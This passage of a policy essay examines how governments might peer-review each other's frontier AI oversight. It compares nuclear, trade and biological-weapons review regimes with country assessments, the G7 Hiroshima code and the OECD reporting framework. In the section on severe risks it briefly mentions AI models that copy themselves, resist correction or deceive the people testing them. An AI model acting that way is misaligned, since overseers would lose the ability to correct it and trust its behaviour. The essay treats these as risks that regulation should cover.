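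Countries outside the EU can choose whether to host a review mission. The United States has hosted one, and a follow-up mission in 2014 closed one of two recommendations and 19 of 20 suggestions, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC's commissioners had to vote on whether to host another. Hanson (2025), in *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-24-0076*, approved part of the staff's proposal and disapproved the rest. Marzano, in *Commissioner Marzano's comments on SECY-24-0076*, voted in favour, arguing that the agency's reputation depends partly on strong relationships with foreign regulators.

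China invited a full mission in 2025. Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA reviews China's nuclear safety framework* reports that the team included regulators from the United States and Russia. The team's main message, according to World Nuclear News' *Chinese regulator must keep up with nuclear expansion, says IAEA*, was that the regulator's staffing must keep pace with a fast-growing industry. This is probably the most hopeful precedent for AI in the system, since rival powers took part in examining one another's oversight and the result included public criticism. It may have been easier because reviewing nuclear safety regulation reveals less about a country's strategic position than reviewing frontier AI would.

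### Would an "IAEA for AI" write such a standard?

In 2023, the UN Secretary-General, the Pope and several companies and academics proposed an IAEA for AI. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) develops the idea in detail. The proposed International AI Agency would write standards for frontier AI, monitor compliance and help more countries benefit from the technology.

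Belfield expects the standards to grow out of existing cooperation. Government AI safety institutes would test the same models, compare methods and agree on the best way to run each test. Once they had all written that method into their national rules, it would in effect be a standard. Governments would use the international AI summits to settle broader questions, such as which levels of risk are unacceptable. Shared standards would give each government some assurance that others weren't undercutting it, and developers would avoid having to satisfy a dozen slightly different regimes.

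Critics of the analogy object that AI is intangible software, whereas inspectors can count nuclear material. Belfield replies that training a frontier model requires enormous, visible data centres, and that the largest training run in 2030 could draw five gigawatts. This is a reasonable answer if the agency will inspect data centres, but it matters less for a peer review.

Belfield borrows mostly from the IAEA's safeguards system. He writes of "safeguard standards" and once of "safeguards for assessing nuclear safety", which conflates the safeguards and safety systems. His agency would monitor firms and facilities, whereas the organisation that Trager and colleagues propose would certify jurisdictions, though he sees this as a difference of degree. He describes rules that governments could impose on developers, including notice before large training runs, protection against theft, reports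 on data centres and sharing of test results. These resemble the duties that the IAEA's standards place on licensees. A peer review would also need a counterpart to GSR Part 1, setting out what the government and its regulator must do, but he doesn't supply one.

Nuclear safety standards also draw on decades of operating experience. Belfield points out that the IAEA began without it in 1957, when countries were still building the first full-scale nuclear power plants, and that its early safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors. He expects tests of AI models to provide evidence that experience can't yet provide, but that evidence would only be about the models. A test might show that a model gives dangerous help with biology, but not whether licensing or compulsory disclosure would have handled the problem better. Regulators learn that from practice, so an early AI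 standard would have to be more tentative about regulatory methods than the nuclear one is now.

The pace of change in AI is a bigger obstacle. Nuclear regulators face new designs too, such as small and transportable reactors, but a reactor typically runs for decades. In September 2024 Belfield named GPT-5 and Gemini 2 among the coming models that safety institutes would test, and both already have successors. A five-year revision would leave any detailed testing standard badly out of date. Much of GSR Part 1 would age better, because duties such as giving the regulator enough competent staff and learning from incidents don't depend on the design of the reactor or AI model. Governments could copy the IAEA's division between Requirements and Guides, keeping the Requirements for AI regulators stable and letting a smaller body revise the technical Guides within months.

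The last difference is that an IRRS team reviews a regulator that already exists. Even Latvia, which has no nuclear power plant, has an office with a quality manual and staff who can spend months on a self-assessment. Many countries have no equivalent for frontier AI. The IAEA has an optional module for countries that are just starting a nuclear power programme, based on a Guide to building the necessary institutions. For AI, most countries would need something like that module first. Reviewers would also be scarce. The IAEA wants at least half of each team to have taken part in an earlier mission, as reviewers or hosts, and nobody would have that experience for the first AI missions.

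## What happens when countries are reviewed without an agreed standard

FATF assessors and IAEA teams work from texts that specify in some detail what to check. Governments also review each other with much less guidance. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) have detailed rules but agreed not to use their reviews to enforce them. Parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety work from broad duties. Some parties to the Biological Weapons Convention invite foreign experts to review how they implement the treaty, which contains little detail on what implementation involves. Governments could start reviewing AI oversight in any of the last three ways without first spending years on a standard.

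### Trade: reviewers who may not enforce the rules

Governments began reviewing each other's trade policies in 1989 and later wrote the arrangement into the agreement that created the WTO. Under an annex to that agreement, the *Trade Policy Review Mechanism*, members examine all of a country's trade policies and practices and their effect on the world trading system, and should take the country's wider economic needs into account. The annex rules out using a review as "a basis for the enforcement of specific obligations", as evidence for a trade dispute, or to impose new commitments.

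The WTO's binding agreements do set a standard, and one member can accuse another of breaking them before a dispute panel. But members kept that standard out of the reviews, so each can judge the country under review by its own idea of good trade policy.

The WTO's review procedure is well organised. The government under review submits a report in an agreed format, and the WTO's secretariat writes a second report on its own responsibility. Members then discuss both at a meeting, and the WTO publishes the reports and the minutes. Since 2019 the four largest traders have been reviewed every three years, the next 16 every five years and most others every seven, according to KEI, a group that follows trade and intellectual property policy. An AI review could likewise examine countries with frontier developers more often than the rest.

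China's ninth review, in July 2024, shows that officials who can't find that a country has broken a rule can still report that others think something is wrong. In its 173-page assessment, the secretariat complained that China disclosed too little about its support for industry, and that the size of the government funds buying stakes in key companies could not be determined, according to Reuters' *China's industrial support programmes lack transparency, WTO says*. On whether the support had led China to build too many factories, the secretariat wrote only of what is "perceived by some as overcapacity". The chair of the review likewise expressed concern about a "perceived trend" towards self-sufficiency in Chinese government purchasing, as quoted by Grier (2024), a trade lawyer.

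WTO members chose their own standards when they reviewed China's trade policies. The United States judged China against the terms on which China had joined the WTO in 2001. In the American statement, *Trade Policy Review of the People's Republic of China*, Bisbee complained that the problems the United States had raised in the previous two reviews were getting worse. Kanth (2024), in *Trade*, reported for the Third World Network that many developing countries praised the same policies. The WTO's *Concluding remarks by the Chairperson* summarized the members' praise, concerns and expectations without deciding between them, and the review mechanism gave the chair no way to settle the disagreement.

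The review still had some value. The secretariat recorded, under its own name, that China, a major economy, had not disclosed enough to be assessed, and China had sent a vice-minister to hear it. The review did not settle the dispute over whether China's policies broke any rule and what it should change.

### Nuclear safety: broad duties and the Vienna Declaration

The Convention on Nuclear Safety, in force since 1996, is a binding treaty for countries with civilian nuclear power plants, though other countries can join. It places duties on governments, but most are very general. For example, each party must set up a regulator with adequate authority and staff and keep it effectively separate from bodies that promote nuclear energy, but the convention doesn't define "adequate" or "effectively".

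About every three years, each party writes a national report on how it meets these duties. The other parties read it, send written questions, and then discuss it with the country's officials at a meeting in Vienna. Unlike in an IAEA mission, nobody visits the regulator, and participants don't have to tie a criticism to a numbered requirement. They can identify good practices and challenges for the country to report on next time. The debates are confidential, and the public summary of the whole meeting needs consensus, so it rarely singles out a country.

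After the Fukushima accident in 2011, some governments wanted the duties to be more specific. Article 18 already required several layers of protection against a release of radioactive material. Switzerland proposed an amendment that would also require designers to aim to avoid releases that contaminate land far from the plant for a long time. The same objective would guide which improvements operators should make to existing plants.

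That second part was harder to accept because many reactors dated from the 1970s and 1980s and some upgrades would be expensive. The United States and other opponents also argued that ratifying an amendment would take years and leave parties bound by different versions of the treaty. In February 2015 a diplomatic conference dropped the amendment and adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety by consensus.

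The declaration isn't binding, but it contains much of what Switzerland had asked for. Under it, new plants should be designed to prevent accidents and to avoid large or early releases if one happens. For existing plants, governments should have safety assessed regularly and make sure "reasonably practicable" improvements are made in good time. Parties also agreed to cover these principles in their later national reports, which gave reviewers more definite things to ask about.

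The declaration did not settle how much an old plant must change. One government can call a new filter or a stronger containment reasonably practicable, another can decide that the cost is out of proportion to the benefit, and both can report that they follow the declaration. Still, the parties came out of the dispute with a clearer objective without reopening the treaty.

### Biological weapons: volunteers and friendly visitors

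The Biological Weapons Convention has banned the development and stockpiling of biological weapons since 1975, but it has no inspectorate. Article IV requires each party to take "any necessary measures" to prohibit and prevent the banned activities on its territory. A country might do this through criminal law, licences for laboratories, export controls or training for scientists. The parties have never agreed on a list of necessary measures.

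France tried out a voluntary peer review in December 2013, when it invited experts from other countries to Paris to examine its national measures. Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg later reviewed one another. The host chose what to present, and the visitors compared it with the general duty in Article IV and with what they knew from their own countries. The visitors could describe useful practices and suggest improvements, but they had no mandate to decide whether the host was complying with the convention. The participants shared the results with the other parties.

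Georgia's review in 2018 was a harder test because Russia had accused the Lugar Center, a laboratory in Tbilisi built with American money, of involvement in secret weapons research. Georgia opened the centre to a group of foreign experts, who praised its transparency. Russia did not take part and kept making the accusation. The visitors had no agreed list of what a laboratory under suspicion would have to show, so their praise could reassure governments that already trusted Georgia but gave the others no particular reason to change their minds. A detailed standard might not have persuaded Russia either, but it would have helped other countries judge whether Russia's objection had any substance.

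Some parties object more generally that voluntary visits could become a substitute for the binding verification system that negotiators failed to agree on in 2001. Supporters reply that the visits were never meant to verify compliance, and that countries learn from them in the meantime. Both arguments have merit, and more than ten years of visits haven't resolved the disagreement or produced a common list of criteria.

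### Rating 24 countries on frontier AI

Nobody has yet run an intergovernmental peer review of AI oversight, but researchers have started to assess countries from public documents. The largest recent assessment focused on frontier AI is *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing. Zeng Yi of Renmin University and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge led the project, and its contributors included Chinese technology companies, the British Standards Institution and the French safety group SaferAI. The writing group came from the conference and Chinese research institutions.

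The team examined 24 countries, including the United States, China, the United Kingdom, India and Brazil. They assessed each country on six dimensions of governance, divided into 22 secondary indicators and 130 yes-or-no questions called tertiary indicators. The answers place a country in one of five tiers on each secondary indicator, which from highest to lowest are S, A, B, C and D. S and A count as "relatively stable arrangements".

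| Dimension | Ratings in tiers S or A | Strongest indicator | Weakest indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions and organisation | 51% | Setting and updating standards (16 of 24 countries) | Resources and the capacity to implement (7) |
| Monitoring, warning and response | 44% | Identifying risks (16) | Registering and auditing AI systems (6) |
| International coordination and capacity building | 41% | Taking part in international bodies (14) | Sharing risk information and joint exercises (7) |
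| Verification and compliance | 36% | Disclosure and transparency (10) | Incident reporting (6) |
| Technical safety and evaluation | 34% | Safety research (11) | Control over deployment (5) |
| Accountability and ecosystem | 27% | Rules for AI agents (about a third) | Data, supply chains and open models (5) |

Countries did best at writing standards and joining international bodies, and worst at measures that could stop or limit a dangerous system. Only five of the 24 reached the top two tiers for control over deployment, which covers approval before release and the power to suspend a system. It also requires a case where the authorities suspended or restricted one. The 13 high-income countries did better overall than the other 11, although countries with similar overall results often had different strengths.

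The World Internet Conference warns against treating its findings as a judgment or ranking of a country's capacity to govern AI. It gives no overall scores and lists countries alphabetically within income groups. It also says that a "no" means only that the researchers found no evidence in the sources they searched, up to the end of August 2026. A government that publishes little, or publishes it where foreigners are unlikely to look, may get more "no" answers than it deserves.

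The disclaimer is sensible, but it doesn't make the grades neutral. Somebody still had to decide which arrangements a country needs for an A.

### Two invented countries and their AI agents

Indicator 5.3 concerns AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks and use tools with little human involvement. Its six questions are simple enough to work through by hand. Suppose a country called Arvania publishes short, voluntary guidance on agents, including limits on the tools they may use. Its cybersecurity agency has also issued a warning about one agent product. Arvania has no law that divides responsibility for AI.

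Belmora has a binding AI law that does not treat agents as a separate category but covers any system able to act on its own. The law limits what such systems may access, requires human approval for dangerous operations, and gives developers, deployers and users different duties. Belmora's companies explain publicly how to trace what their agents have done. Its regulator recently forced one of them to correct a faulty agent.

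| Indicator | What it asks for | Arvania | Belmora |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3.1 | An official document specifically on agents | Yes | No |
| 5.3.2 | Official limits on agents' identity, permissions or tools | Yes | Yes |
| 5.3.3 | Human oversight or approval for high-risk operations | No | Yes |
| 5.3.4 | Separate legal duties for developers, deployers and users | No | Yes |
| 5.3.5 | Published logs or explanations of how to trace agents' actions | No | Yes |
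| 5.3.6 | Official action on a specific agent product since 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| **Tier** | | **A** | **C** |

To get an A, a country must meet indicators 5.3.1 and 5.3.6 and at least one of 5.3.2 and 5.3.3. Arvania meets these requirements. Without its product warning, it would still get a B, since 5.3.1 alone is enough for that grade. Belmora meets every indicator except 5.3.1, but it can't rise above C because tiers S, A and B all require that one.

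If Belmora's regulator copied the relevant parts of the law into a booklet called "Rules for AI agents", the country would meet every condition for an S and move from the fourth tier to the first, even though no duties had changed. The grade also depends on what counts as action. Arvania's warning and Belmora's compulsory correction both satisfy 5.3.6, though a reviewer can learn much more about the regulator's power from the correction.

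The rule can reasonably be defended. Agents raise their own problems, such as how one agent proves its identity to another, and a general law may leave companies unsure how to handle them. A government that has written a document on agents has at least thought about the subject. The World Internet Conference also published every tier rule in full, so anyone can find and dispute this weakness. But Belmora's government could fairly object that it never agreed to be judged on whether it had a separate document.

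Other indicators contain similar choices. A country can't score above C on registering and auditing AI systems unless it has a registration or filing scheme. China already makes some providers file their algorithms, but a country that relies on developers to publish their safety frameworks might have no such scheme. Its government could easily respond to a low grade by saying that the grade reflects a different approach, not weaker oversight. The requirement isn't evidence that the team set out to favour China, and a registration scheme could be good policy anywhere.

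### A scoring system that assumes the standard exists

*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) takes nearly the opposite approach to agents. It gives a country credit for covering advanced systems whatever terminology the country uses, and notes that general duties on risk, oversight or cybersecurity may already apply to agents. Belmora would probably do well under this framework.

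Their framework has five categories and 25 criteria, each divided into sub-criteria that an evaluator scores from 1 to 5. It covers what a country's policies provide on paper. Evaluators first fix a list of official documents and a cutoff date, so that they can't add a favorable document later, and they must cite a provision for each score. If the evidence is missing, they mark the item "not scorable" and leave it out of the average. This is fairer to a government with a poor website than counting the item as a "no".

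Prabhakar and colleagues also separate a policy's detail from its legal force. For legal force, the EU's AI Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act would get a 5, while Singapore's main governance framework, which is detailed but voluntary, would get a 2. By default, Prabhakar and colleagues leave out state and provincial law, whereas the World Internet Conference may count it. This difference could matter a great deal for the United States, whose main laws on frontier developers come from the states. Two careful teams could therefore reach different conclusions about American oversight even if they agreed on the quality of every rule.

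Under sub-criterion 16.1, evaluators then score whether a country's policy aligns with "relevant international standards". The policy gets a 1 if it doesn't consider them, and a 5 if it aligns with them comprehensively and the country helped write them. The sub-criterion doesn't name the standards, so one evaluator might think of technical standards that companies use to organise their risk management, and another of the G7's code of conduct for developers. A country that followed the first and ignored the second could get a 4 from one evaluator and a 2 from the other without either making a mistake.

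A two-point disagreement on 16.1 would move the overall score by less than 0.03 on the five-point scale. Each category counts for a fifth of the overall score, each criterion in this category for a fifth of the category, and 16.1 for a third of its criterion, so 16.1 carries about 1.3 percent of the total weight.

The same gap matters more in the framework's score for coverage of advanced AI. To earn a 4, a country needs "clear standards" that cover "the main risks", but evaluators must decide for themselves which risks those are and how clear the standards must be. FATF assessors also use judgment, but they start from criteria that governments have accepted.

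Prabhakar and colleagues acknowledge that the rubric contains normative choices, and they have not yet applied it to a country's complete set of policies. They want several evaluators to score each country independently and publish how far they agreed before discussing their differences. This would show whether evaluators read the rubric in the same way, but not whether China or the United States accepts it as a fair description of good oversight.

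### Should governments start anyway?

The case against starting without a standard is fairly strong. Reviewers who lack agreed criteria will use their own, as the United States did with China's trade policy and as the two AI assessments do with agents and state law. The government under review can then dismiss an unwelcome finding as a foreign preference. Comparisons between countries also become unreliable, because different review teams might ask for different things. This problem would be worse for AI than for most fields, since the countries with the most advanced developers are rivals and disagree about what needs regulating.

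An agreed standard would narrow these disputes but wouldn't end them. WTO members have binding agreements and still argue constantly about what they mean. But when a reviewer can cite a criterion, the argument moves from what the country should have been doing to whether it meets that criterion, which outsiders can check.

The main argument for starting early is that governments may accept a review more readily when it can't hurt them much. By the end of 2016, WTO members had completed 452 trade reviews covering 153 of the organization's 164 members, according to the WTO's *Trade Policy Reviews* (2017). The reviewed members included the largest trading powers, which often quarrel about trade. It is hard to prove that the ban on enforcement made this possible, because WTO membership requires accepting the reviews. Still, governments would probably have fought much harder over the secretariat's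 wording if a rival could have used it in a dispute. Regular reviews also make officials collect information, explain their policies and meet their counterparts in other countries.

Early reviews could also supply material for a standard. The parties to the nuclear convention had been reviewing each other for more than a decade before they adopted the Vienna Declaration, and the FATF's members spent the 1990s reviewing each other without a shared methodology. These precedents are imperfect, because the nuclear parties had detailed IAEA standards and a major accident to motivate them, and the FATF already had its Recommendations. The visits under the Biological Weapons Convention had no comparable standards or accident behind them, and they haven't led to common criteria.

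Some material for an AI standard already exists. Of the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped, sixteen had provisions in at least three of four areas: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. Eleven had provisions in all four, which may be the beginning of a consensus, though only five had more than one provision in every area. A standard based only on what most governments do now might require little more than a strategy, some voluntary guidance and a testing institute without powers. Reviewers would need to record both which practices were common and which didn't work.

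Relying on volunteers would also make the material less representative. France and the Benelux countries had little to fear from a friendly visit, and the first governments to invite an AI review would likely be those proud of their systems. A small group of countries could reduce this problem by agreeing that every member will be reviewed in turn, and by including the home country of at least one frontier developer.

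Governments could also agree on the questions before they agree on the right answers. WTO members report in a common format even though the reviews have no pass mark. An AI review could ask every government whether its regulator can see a developer's safety tests, what happened the last time a test went badly, and who has the power to delay a release. The answers would be comparable from the first round, and drafters could later turn the useful questions into criteria. Agreeing on questions is much less work than agreeing on a full standard, though governments would still argue about what to ask.

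The terms of an early review might be difficult to change later. WTO members have changed how often reviews take place, but after more than three decades the reviews still have no legal force. The WTO's 2025 overview of trade policy developments, prepared under the same mechanism, came with a notice that it has no legal effect on members' rights and obligations. Governments that join an AI review on the promise that nobody will grade them may hold the others to that promise. If the founding governments want criteria, they would do better to include a date for adopting them in the original agreement, while everyone still wants to join.

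## The G7 Hiroshima code and the OECD reporting framework

The OECD already runs an international questionnaire on how companies manage advanced AI. Companies use it to describe how they follow a code of conduct that the G7, a group of seven large democracies, issued in 2023. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have taken part, and more than fifty governments support the process behind the code. That makes the code an obvious candidate for a reference standard, but it was written for developers, and a peer review would need to judge governments.

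### Eleven actions for developers

Japan held the G7 presidency in 2023, while ChatGPT and similar products were spreading quickly. At the Hiroshima summit that May, the leaders started the Hiroshima AI Process, talks on the risks and opportunities of AI. The talks produced the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* and a companion set of guiding principles. The leaders welcomed both texts in a joint statement, G7 (2023), and promised to review and update them. The code is voluntary and builds on the OECD's AI Principles, a separate text that partly addresses governments.

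The code's eleven actions fall roughly into four groups:

- Actions 1, 2 and 6 concern risk and security. Developers should test their systems and reduce the risks they find, keep watching for weaknesses and misuse after release, and protect their systems from theft.
- Actions 3, 4 and 5 concern openness and internal rules. Developers should publish what their systems can and can't do, share information about risks and incidents, and adopt risk management policies.
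- Actions 7, 10 and 11 cover ways to identify AI-generated content, the use of international technical standards, and the handling of data, including personal and copyrighted material.
- Actions 8 and 9 concern priorities, namely safety research and AI that helps with problems such as climate change and disease.

Some actions are much more specific than others. Under action 6, developers should "implement robust security controls, including physical security, cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards". The explanatory text adds that they should limit access to model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. A reviewer would know which controls to look for but not how strong they must be, for example whether they must stop a foreign intelligence service or only a careless employee.

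Action 9 is to "prioritize the development of advanced AI systems to address the world's greatest challenges". Any large developer could probably claim to be doing this.

### How the OECD collects the reports

The G7 governments promised in the code to develop ways of monitoring it, and in 2024, under Italy's presidency, they asked the OECD to develop them. According to the G7's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024), 20 organisations from 10 countries tested a draft questionnaire between July and September that year. The OECD launched the finished version in February 2025, at the AI Action Summit in Paris.

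This first version, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, had seven sections of mostly open-ended questions and followed the code closely. On information security, for example, the OECD asked how a company limits access to unreleased model weights, how often it reviews its security measures, and whether it has a programme to detect insider threats. A company could answer the last question truthfully with just "yes", although the OECD wanted explanations.

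To be eligible for the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) reporting framework, an organisation must develop or deploy advanced AI and come from an OECD country, a member of the Global Partnership on AI, or another jurisdiction that adheres to the OECD's recommendation on AI (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *The HAIP Reporting Framework*).

The OECD's checks are mostly clerical. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, staff confirm that an organisation is eligible, has answered every question and has supplied working links. They don't check whether the answers are true, which the organisation attests to itself. The OECD publishes the report in full, then adds the organisation's name and logo to a public page, with a notice that the listing neither endorses the organisation's practices nor certifies that it complies with the code.

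The OECD can remove an organisation from the page for failing to report for more than a year, giving inaccurate information, or acting contrary to its own report. But OECD staff don't verify the substance of the reports, so someone else would usually have to discover any inaccuracy.

The OECD estimates that the questionnaire takes about three to four hours to complete. The self-assessment for an IAEA mission takes months. The shorter time is reasonable for a voluntary exercise that small firms can join, but the reports are likely to contain less evidence as a result.

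### What the first round produced

The OECD published 19 reports in spring 2025, which it announced in *A milestone in international AI transparency*. It had 25 by the end of the year. Its analysis *How are AI developers managing risks?* (2025) covered the first 20.

The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* summarizes the main findings. Developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they add safeguards. Companies with consumer products tended to publish documents about their models, while those selling to other businesses disclosed information mainly through contracts. Larger firms were trying out watermarks and similar ways to identify AI-generated content, but few had adopted them. Several participants said that filling in the questionnaire had improved communication between their technical, legal and executive teams.

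These findings are about companies, so a peer reviewer could learn little from them about governments. The reports do contain some indirect evidence about regulation, as Hersey (2025) noted in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?* that companies emphasised EU legislation as an influence on their AI governance. A reviewer would still need to find out what EU regulators had done to check the results.

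The reports were also hard to compare. Bogen and colleagues read 24 of them and found that 13 organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one focused on models. Their appendix lists Microsoft's report at 60 pages, OpenAI's at 30, Google's at 28 and Anthropic's at 10. Length alone is a poor guide to quality, because some companies linked to longer documents. But a linked web page can change after the report is published, so readers can't always tell what the company was claiming at the time.

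More seriously, most organisations didn't clearly separate measures already in use from those they were planning or testing. They described tests of their models but rarely gave error rates or other results. Bogen and colleagues concluded that most answers were general and difficult to verify. The Brookings Institution, which published their study, receives donations from Google, Microsoft and Amazon, so the researchers were not obviously hostile to the industry.

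Participants strongly objected to any ranking of the reports, arguing that it could punish honesty. The worry is fair as long as nobody verifies the answers, because a company that admits a weakness would rank below one that hides it. FATF assessors can grade countries partly because they don't have to rely on a government's own account of what it does.

### Version 2.0 and the companies that have used it

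The OECD launched a new version of the questionnaire on 28 May 2026. According to OECD (2026), it distinguishes between model developers, which train models; application developers, which build products on them; and deployers, which put AI systems to use. Each can focus on the questions relevant to its role. The new version is simpler for small firms and covers AI agents, and several questions now combine tick boxes with written answers.

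More than 50 organisations pledged to use the OECD reporting framework, or 57 according to a guide from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. By the end of November, about 20 of them had reports on the OECD's list. Anthropic also reported, although it was not among the organisations named at the launch. Google appears to have reported again.

| Developer | First version, 2025 | Version 2.0, by 30 November 2026 |
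|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Reported | Reported |
| OpenAI | Reported | Reported |
| Microsoft | Reported | Reported |
| Google | Reported | Appears to have reported |
| Amazon | Reported | Pledged, no report listed |
| Cohere | No report | Reported |
| Mistral AI | No report | Pledged, no report listed |
| Meta | No report | No report |
| xAI | No report | No report |

No Chinese developer appears in either round. The 35 reports under version 2.0 include ten from France, eight from Japan and seven from the United States. They come from organizations as varied as OpenAI, the Paris public transport operator and a South Korean preparatory school. The OECD wanted this breadth, and a transport operator's account of how it buys and supervises AI may help other operators. But a reviewer would learn little from it about severe risks from frontier models.

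The OECD originally asked for reports by 1 September 2026 for its next analysis, but it has moved the cutoff to 15 January 2027, according to its post *Inside AI risk management*. The full analysis is not out yet, but that post and a second one give early results from the 31 reports submitted between June and September.

The second post, the OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, reports that 26 of the 31 organisations build or deploy AI agents. Of those, 20 described specific practices for identifying agents' risks. Only eight said that they assess the whole system, including the tools an agent can use, the data it can reach and the other software it connects to. These figures are more useful than the first round's general descriptions because the OECD can ask the same questions next year and compare the answers. They still depend on what companies choose to report about themselves.

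### The five tests

The code fails the first test, that a standard must address governments. It does remind states of their human rights obligations and lets them implement the actions in their own ways, and the G7 governments promised to work on monitoring. But the instructions are otherwise for organisations, which should follow them "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches". The G7 expected governments to write their own rules but did not specify what those rules should contain.

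The code does a little better on assessability. Under action 3, developers should publish a transparency report for every significant new release, with details of their safety evaluations and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system behave harmfully. A reviewer could check whether such a report exists, but it would be harder to decide whether the information was "meaningful", as the code requires. Many other actions depend on terms such as "appropriate" and "where feasible", and the code has no equivalent of the FATF's Methodology to define them.

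The code's best feature is its coverage of severe risks. Action 1 lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, interference with critical infrastructure, and models that copy themselves or train other models. It doesn't mention models that resist correction or deceive the people testing them, which is now a significant gap.

The questionnaire doesn't make full use of this list. The first version asked how a company classifies AI risks, but a company could answer every question without mentioning biological weapons. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unmitigated?* that version 2.0 doesn't ask which risks a company faces or which safeguard deals with which risk.

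Saeri and colleagues examined public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies. Among those that develop general-purpose AI, 85 percent acknowledged discrimination as a risk, while 15 percent acknowledged misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims that people did not intend. This suggests that companies leave out some risks when they can choose what to report. OpenAI and Anthropic were not publicly traded, so the sample excluded them and the result can't be applied to them. It is still a good reason to ask every developer about a fixed list of risks.

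Acceptance is harder to judge. The G7 includes the United States, home to most of the leading developers, and a Friends Group of 57 countries and one region supports the Hiroshima process. Bogen and colleagues found that 13 of those countries, including the United Arab Emirates, Indonesia and Vietnam, did not meet the eligibility rules for reporting, though three of the 13 are EU members whose position is unclear. A government can therefore support the process even if its own companies cannot take part.

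China is the larger problem, since it isn't in the G7 and had no part in writing the code. It's also unclear how much the existing support would help. Governments gave up very little by endorsing a voluntary text for companies, and they have not agreed to let other governments judge them by it.

The G7 describes the code as a living document but has not changed its eleven actions since 2023. The OECD has updated the questionnaire faster, replacing it about 15 months after the launch and adding AI agents, which the code doesn't mention by name. This resembles the IAEA's division between Requirements and Guides, except that the IAEA has standing committees for the upper layers too. The G7 has no permanent secretariat and its presidency changes every year, so revising the code depends on the next host's interest.

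### Rewriting action 6 as a duty of government

The Hiroshima code is addressed to companies rather than governments, which is probably harder to fix than most of these weaknesses. The FATF's rule on suspicious transactions also covers what companies do, but it is addressed to governments, which are supposed to make companies comply. Governments could try rewording the Hiroshima code's action on security the same way.

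The shortest rewrite would be "governments should ensure that frontier developers implement robust security controls". As with pre-release testing, the word "ensure" leaves open what the government itself must do. A usable version needs several additions, which might look like this:

| What a reviewer needs to know | Possible criterion for a government |
|---|---|
| Who has the duty? | The law identifies which developers and data centres it covers, and an authority can revise the threshold. |
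| What must they do? | Binding rules require them to protect unreleased model weights from outsiders and insiders, to a stated level. |
| Who checks? | A named authority has the staff and legal power to inspect sites, demand records and commission simulated attacks. |
| What happens after a failure? | The authority can order repairs, impose penalties and suspend risky work. |
| Does it work? | The authority finds serious weaknesses, and developers fix them promptly. |

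The first four rows concern technical compliance and the last concerns effectiveness. The code supplies only part of the second row, and everything else would be new. The code lists the weights as something to protect and insiders as a threat, but it does not specify the required level of protection.

A developer can answer the OECD's question about insider threats by stating in its report that it has a programme to detect them. Under the rewritten duty, reviewers would ask the authority whether it had examined the programme, what it found and what the developer then changed. If officials had only read the report on the OECD's website, the country would do badly on effectiveness, however good the programme was.

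Governments would probably argue most about the second row. Security that could defeat a foreign intelligence service is expensive, and developers would warn that it slows their research. Some governments would also object to the word "binding". A country might get the same result through government contracts or an agreement that lets its intelligence agency test a developer's defences. Drafters could allow such alternatives, as the FATF does with functional equivalents, provided the authority can show what it found and what happened next.

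Reviewers from rival countries shouldn't see a list of a developer's unrepaired weaknesses. They could instead look at how many inspections took place, roughly how serious the findings were and how long the repairs took. This would be weaker evidence than the inspection reports, but a country that had carried out no inspections would still be easy to spot.

The criteria must also work for countries without a frontier developer. Many of these countries may have data centres that hold the weights of foreign models, and the same duty could apply there. If a country has neither frontier developers nor such data centres, reviewers could mark the duty as not applicable.

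Actions 1 to 6 could all be converted in roughly this way, because each describes something a regulator could require and check. Converting action 9 would be less useful, because funding AI for medicine or climate research doesn't show whether a government supervises dangerous models.

### Using the code and the reports in a review

Even with all this rewriting, the code would save governments some work. The G7 members, including the United States, have already agreed on a list of subjects that includes several severe risks. Negotiators could start with the subjects in actions 1 to 6 and spend their time deciding what governments should do about each one.

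The OECD also has experience that a new organisation would lack. Its staff have supported peer reviews in other fields for decades and now collect AI reports from several leading developers every year. They could write a government version of the questionnaire with the same sections. In the section where a company explains how it tests a model before release, its government would explain how officials know whether the tests took place and what they could do about a bad result.

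The company reports could then serve as evidence. Reviewers could read what a developer says about itself before a country visit and compare it with what the regulator knows. In the EU, the regulator may already hold much of the relevant information. The French safety centre CeSIA compared version 2.0 with the EU's AI Act and its code of practice, and the OECD's *Bridging frameworks* gives the results. CeSIA found that 80 percent of the questions refer to requirements in the EU rules, and that 58 percent of those, or a little under half of all the questions, align strongly or partially with the rules.

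Reporting is voluntary, so reviewers would find gaps. Fewer than half of the 17 organisations on the task force that helped to develop the framework reported in the first round, and reviewers of the United States would have no reports from Meta or xAI. Bogen and colleagues suggest that governments and large customers could encourage participation by treating a meaningful report as an advantage in procurement.

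Using the reports this way might also make them less candid. Many are already vague, even though companies know that nobody will grade their answers. If a careless sentence could count against a developer's home government in an international review, the developer's lawyers would presumably cut it. Reviewers would therefore need evidence obtained by a regulator under its own legal powers, and a government without such powers would have little to show them.

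## The Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments

No Chinese developer has reported under the Hiroshima code, but three Chinese companies have signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the United Kingdom and South Korea announced at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. The signatories also promised not to develop or release a model if they can't keep its risks below a level they have defined in advance, which is harder than filling in a questionnaire.

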